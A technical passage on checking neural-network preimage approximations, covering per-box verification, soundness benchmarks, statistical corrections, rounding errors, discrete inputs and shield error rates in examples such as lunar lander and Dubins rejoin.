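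For RF-ProVe's 136 boxes on Dubins rejoin, this would take 136 queries, or at most 4.4 hours with the limit of 116 seconds per query that the verification competition uses for ACAS Xu. If a box fails, the verifier returns a counterexample, and the user can discard the box or cut it near the counterexample and check both parts. Removing boxes reduces the coverage, so it needs a new estimate afterwards.

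PREMAP's polytopes are also worth checking this way if the method has split neurons beyond the first layer, because replacing a curved boundary with a plane can let wrong inputs in. Describing the slanted sides of these polytopes requires linear constraints on the inputs. Ladner and colleagues report that VNN-LIB 2.0, the new version of the competition's specification language, supports these constraints, but tools do not yet handle every feature of the language.

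The verifier may have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues describe two benchmarks that test for wrong answers. SAT ReLU contains 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas translated into networks, so the right answers are known in advance. SoundnessBench includes problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples that gradient-based searches struggle to find. If a verifier returns UNSAT on a problem with a known counterexample, its other proofs are also in doubt. A sampled violation inside a box the verifier has certified is equally serious, unless rounding explains it.

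### Correcting for many boxes

If verifying each box takes too long, the alternative is a statistical test, which must account for the number of boxes. For 1,024 boxes, RF-ProVe's usual 1,379 samples per box add up to about 1.4 million runs. Correcting for the number of boxes raises this to 2,761 samples per box, or about 2.8 million runs, which is practical for a small network.

If many accepted boxes fail a second test on new samples, the first test was too lenient and let too many boxes pass by luck.

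The error rate of the union of the boxes needs its own test because the boxes can overlap. If the true rate is 0.3%, a sample of 1,379 points from the union would almost always include an error, so requiring a sample with no errors is too strict. Drawing a larger sample and counting the errors is better.

Suppose that 60 of 20,000 points sampled uniformly from the union are errors. If the true error rate were 0.5%, the expected count would be 100, and the probability of 60 or fewer errors would be far below 0.1%. The sample therefore supports the 0.5% limit with more than 99.9% confidence. A count near 100 would be inconclusive, and a much higher count would show that the error rate exceeds the limit.

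### Rounding, discrete inputs and real use

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In the two-neuron example, the input (0.75, 0.45) lies on the edge of the inner box x1 ≥ 3/4, where y is exactly 0. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, the sum 0.75 + 0.45 comes out slightly too low, and the computed output is about −5.6 × 10^−17. This input is therefore unsafe according to the proof but safe when the program runs.

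When judging counterexamples in the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues ran each one on a fixed version of the software, because different programs can round differently. If a counterexample's output missed the required condition by no more than 10^−4, the tool that submitted it still got its points, but the counterexample did not count against tools that had answered UNSAT.

When computing a preimage, adding a safety margin to the output constraint helps guard against rounding errors. For example, requiring y ≥ 10^−6 instead of y ≥ 0 moves the edge of the box to x1 = 0.7500005. The margin should exceed the largest rounding error expected on the hardware that will run the network. Rounding errors cause tiny violations near the boundary of the returned set, which may disappear at higher precision. A large violation well inside the set points to a bug.

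Discrete inputs can cause a more serious problem. The lunar lander network has two inputs that indicate whether each leg is touching the ground. The simulator always sets these to 0 or 1, but Zhang and colleagues use a test domain where both range from 0.9 to 1. The only realistic points in this domain have both indicators equal to 1, and the set of these points has zero volume.

A proven inner bound is still valid at those points, but its coverage there could be very different from the reported 75%. The sampling methods' error limit does not apply there, since a set with a 0.5% error rate could be wrong at every realistic point. The remedy is to fix both indicators at 1, sample the other six inputs and recalculate coverage and error. If the figures change substantially, the original ones described mostly impossible inputs. For sensors with limited resolution, a similar check is to round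 the samples to values the sensor can produce.

The lunar lander domain includes states in which both legs touch the ground while the craft is well above the landing pad and falling fast. Even possible inputs are rarely distributed uniformly, so recorded inputs from real use are more representative. The user can measure how many of them lie outside the studied domain, where the preimage result doesn't cover them, how many lie in the returned set, and how many of those in the set are wrong. If the error rate is much higher than in the uniform sample, the errors are concentrated where the system operates.

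PREMAP2 can give more weight to likely inputs when it estimates volumes. However, a few heavily weighted samples may then determine the result. The effective sample size measures this:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

If a tenth of the samples have equal weight and the rest have none, n_eff is a tenth of the actual sample size. In the income-prediction test on the larger network, *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* reports effective sample sizes of about 4% of the actual size for women and 7% for men. A low n_eff is a warning sign, and so are estimates that change noticeably from one random seed to another.

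### When an error rate of 0.3% matters

An error rate of 0.3% is harmless if the program checks every input before using it, as Clement and colleagues do when they train a safety certificate on states drawn from an approximate violation set. The program would discard about 3 of every 1,000 states because they aren't violations. Even at an error rate of 30%, about 700 would remain for training.

The same error rate can be dangerous in a shield. Suppose a shield in the two-neuron example treats every input with x1 ≤ 0.54 as safe. This box contains the tips of both unsafe prongs, and the tips have a combined area of 0.0016. The box has area 0.54, so its error rate is about 0.3%.

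If each input were an independent, uniform draw from the box, the chance of at least one unsafe input would pass 50% after 234 steps, or about 23 seconds at ten steps per second. Real inputs could be much worse, because every step is unsafe if the system settles near (0.53, 0.01), where y = 0.02. An attacker who can choose the input needs to find only one unsafe point.

A decision verifier would reject this box and return a counterexample. Shrinking the box to x1 < 1/2 discards about 7% of it to eliminate an error of 0.3%, but the shield can then treat every input in the box as safe.
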